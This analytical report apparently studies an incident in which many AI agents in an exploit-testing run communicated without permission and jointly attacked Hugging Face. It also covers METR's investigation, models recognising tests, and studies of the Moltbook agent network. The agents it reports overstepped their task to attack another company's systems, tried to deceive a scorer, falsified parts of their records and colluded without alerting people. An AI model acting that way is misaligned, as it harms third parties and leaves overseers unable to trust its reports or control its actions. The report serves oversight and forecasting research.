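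The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. A forecaster who knew the agents' abilities and instructions, but not this mistaken belief, would have had little reason to expect the attack.

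Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the others, and METR noticed no free riding. In a public goods game, this would count as a high rate of cooperation. Here the agents cooperated with one another against the interests of OpenAI and Hugging Face, so a cooperation score is hard to interpret without knowing who benefits.

### What METR could observe

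Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. To check the transcripts for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the senders. They found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages and a likely sender for six of the other seven. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

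In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of what they did, because they were testing ways to fool the scorer. METR found only small and obvious cases, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had agents using GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack used this model, and nearly all the others used an unreleased OpenAI research model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled its investigators.

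### Inferring the agents' motives

The analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
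| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and considers these two motives hard to tell apart.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find solutions. METR's results suggest that this was only part of the explanation. Forecasts depend on the explanation, because removing the answers from Hugging Face might deter an agent looking only for answers but not one trying to understand the scorer.

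Reasoning written during a task is probably better evidence of motive than a questionnaire, but it can still omit what drove the decision. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join for that reason. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. An agent's recognition that something was wrong was therefore a poor predictor of what it would do.

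One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it," which suggests that agents influenced one another. But most were copies of the same model facing similar obstacles, so many might have made the same choice independently. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show identical agents different numbers of peers taking part. METR could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had shut it down. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

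### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Neither report describes an earlier test of whether agents working on separate tasks would communicate without permission, or a forecast that they would attack another company. ExploitGym measured what each agent could do. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, which a capability score counts only as failures. Yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, so what the agents did after failing mattered more than the failures.

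OpenAI had warnings from earlier runs. The table separates what its staff knew before testing resumed on July 7 from what they learned after the incident by reviewing old records.

| Finding | When OpenAI's staff learned of it |
|---|---|
| An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Around late May |
| Agents in an ExploitGym run were using a message board | Late June |
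| Someone had gained administrator control of the service that carried the messages | July 5 |
| Serious unauthorised communication had increased during training | After the incident |
| Agents could become more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned | After the incident |

In June, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the discovery on July 5, OpenAI replaced the service and blocked the known weaknesses. OpenAI says the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

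A forecast that agents would repeat what they had done in May and June would have correctly predicted that they would try to communicate, but not that 700 of them would take part in an attack. A forecaster could also reasonably have expected the repairs to work. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a held-out test, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to this incident. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

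### Why testing agents one at a time was not enough

If agents really are isolated, testing them individually is a reasonable way to forecast what many of them will do. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an attack by itself. A test of 100 agents would have a 90% chance of finding no attackers, and a group of 1,200 isolated agents would include about one on average.

Now suppose the agents can communicate, and 90% will join an attack once another agent has started one. There is a 70% chance that at least one of the 1,200 starts an attack, and if that happens, more than 1,000 take part. Testing each agent alone would give the same results in both cases.

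To forecast the second case, a researcher would need to know how likely an agent is to join, given what its peers have done and said. Baumann and Starnini measured a response function of this kind for sharing posts, but OpenAI had assumed that the ExploitGym agents would have no peers to respond to. Among agents already on the message board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them made a breakthrough, so a forecast would also have needed to include the effect of a peer's success.

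### Models that recognise tests

The ExploitGym agents knew that they were being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model that recognises tests can look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real uses as tests, it will break the rule in 2% of tests and 8% of real uses. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that evaluators should allow for systems that understand their situation and act strategically. They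 recommend using game theory to check whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour in use.

In July, the agents behaved badly even though they knew it was a test. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Although the damage to Hugging Face was real, a test can therefore also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a product.

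A model's performance may also depend on what it is told a task is for. Suppose a model completes half of a set of coding tasks when told that they are for a commercial product, but only a third of a matched set when told that they are for safety research. Someone who had seen only the first result would overestimate how many of the safety tasks the model would complete.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, gives researchers a much larger population to observe. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents would solve problems together. They posted three kinds of task from accounts they had created to look like ordinary agents.

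| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply from other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a very difficult exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% |
| Solve a school maths problem using facts from several comments | 103 | 90.3% |
| Continue counting from a number | 50 | 70.0% |

A forecast that nobody would reply would have been right for most posts of every kind. When agents tried the tasks, they could often do them. They solved the school maths problem in 11 of 12 attempts, although only six of the 17 replies to the counting posts continued the sequence correctly. In a wider sample of Moltbook posts, discussions rarely went beyond one round of replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are limited mainly by how little they interact rather than by a lack of ability. But they counted replies, not views, so some posts may have gone unanswered because few agents saw them.

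Anyone who used these results, published in April 2026, to forecast the ExploitGym run would have expected agents mostly to ignore one another. But an agent on Moltbook gains little by solving a stranger's maths problem, whereas the agents in July had a common obstacle and could use one another's discoveries. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate. How much agents interact in one population is therefore weak evidence of how much they will interact in another with different goals and training.

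### Human influence on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents may also be doing what their owners told them to do. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some people bypassed the checks meant to keep humans out and ran spam campaigns. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), Lee, Bu and colleagues argue that public posts alone can't show how far an agent's actions are its own. Forecasting an agent's posts may therefore partly mean forecasting its owner's behaviour.

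*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looks for human influence in the timing of posts. It uses the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is higher when the gaps are less regular. An agent that posts every 30 minutes scores 0. One with gaps of 5, 5, 5 and 105 minutes has the same average gap but scores about 1.4. The paper treats scores above 1 as a sign that a person has intervened.

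*Autoreflection* (2026) agrees that very regular posting shows automation but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove a person was involved. An agent may post at irregular times because another agent mentioned it or its owner's laptop shut down. Regular posting also doesn't show that the agent chose what to say, since its owner may have given it detailed instructions the day before.

Some studies do not establish whether the accounts they study belong to agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but its researchers did not verify that every account was non-human. They also had no comparable data from a human platform, so they could not tell which patterns were specific to agents.

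### Records and forecasts that would make these populations useful

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by running their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put agents with known settings on Moltbook and ran each for about 400 sessions in a week. But the agents had instructions to reply to any comments on their posts in every session, so the number of replies is weak evidence of whether an agent would reply by choice.

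To test forecasts on a population like this, researchers would need to record each agent's model, instructions and tools, along with every change to them. They would also need to know which messages each agent saw, including those it ignored, and which actions a person requested. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) includes an interview guide with a question about how owners have changed their agents' instructions, but a dated record would be more reliable than the owners' memories. The July incident shows that agents must not be able to alter these records. The records should also include the time of each action, which METR had to estimate.

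Researchers would then have to publish forecasts before the agents interact, as they would in a full test with human participants. For a test like ExploitGym, they could forecast how many agents will contact others without permission, how many will join a forbidden project and how many will report it to a person. Large attacks are too rare to check many forecasts against, but agents break smaller rules more often. Researchers could fit a predictor to some runs and test it on later runs with new tasks or a new model.

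According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Researchers could test both by recording their predictions, then running copies of the agents in a closed imitation of the original environment, with and without each remedy. A useful baseline prediction would be that agents will again look for a way to communicate, as they did in May, June and July.
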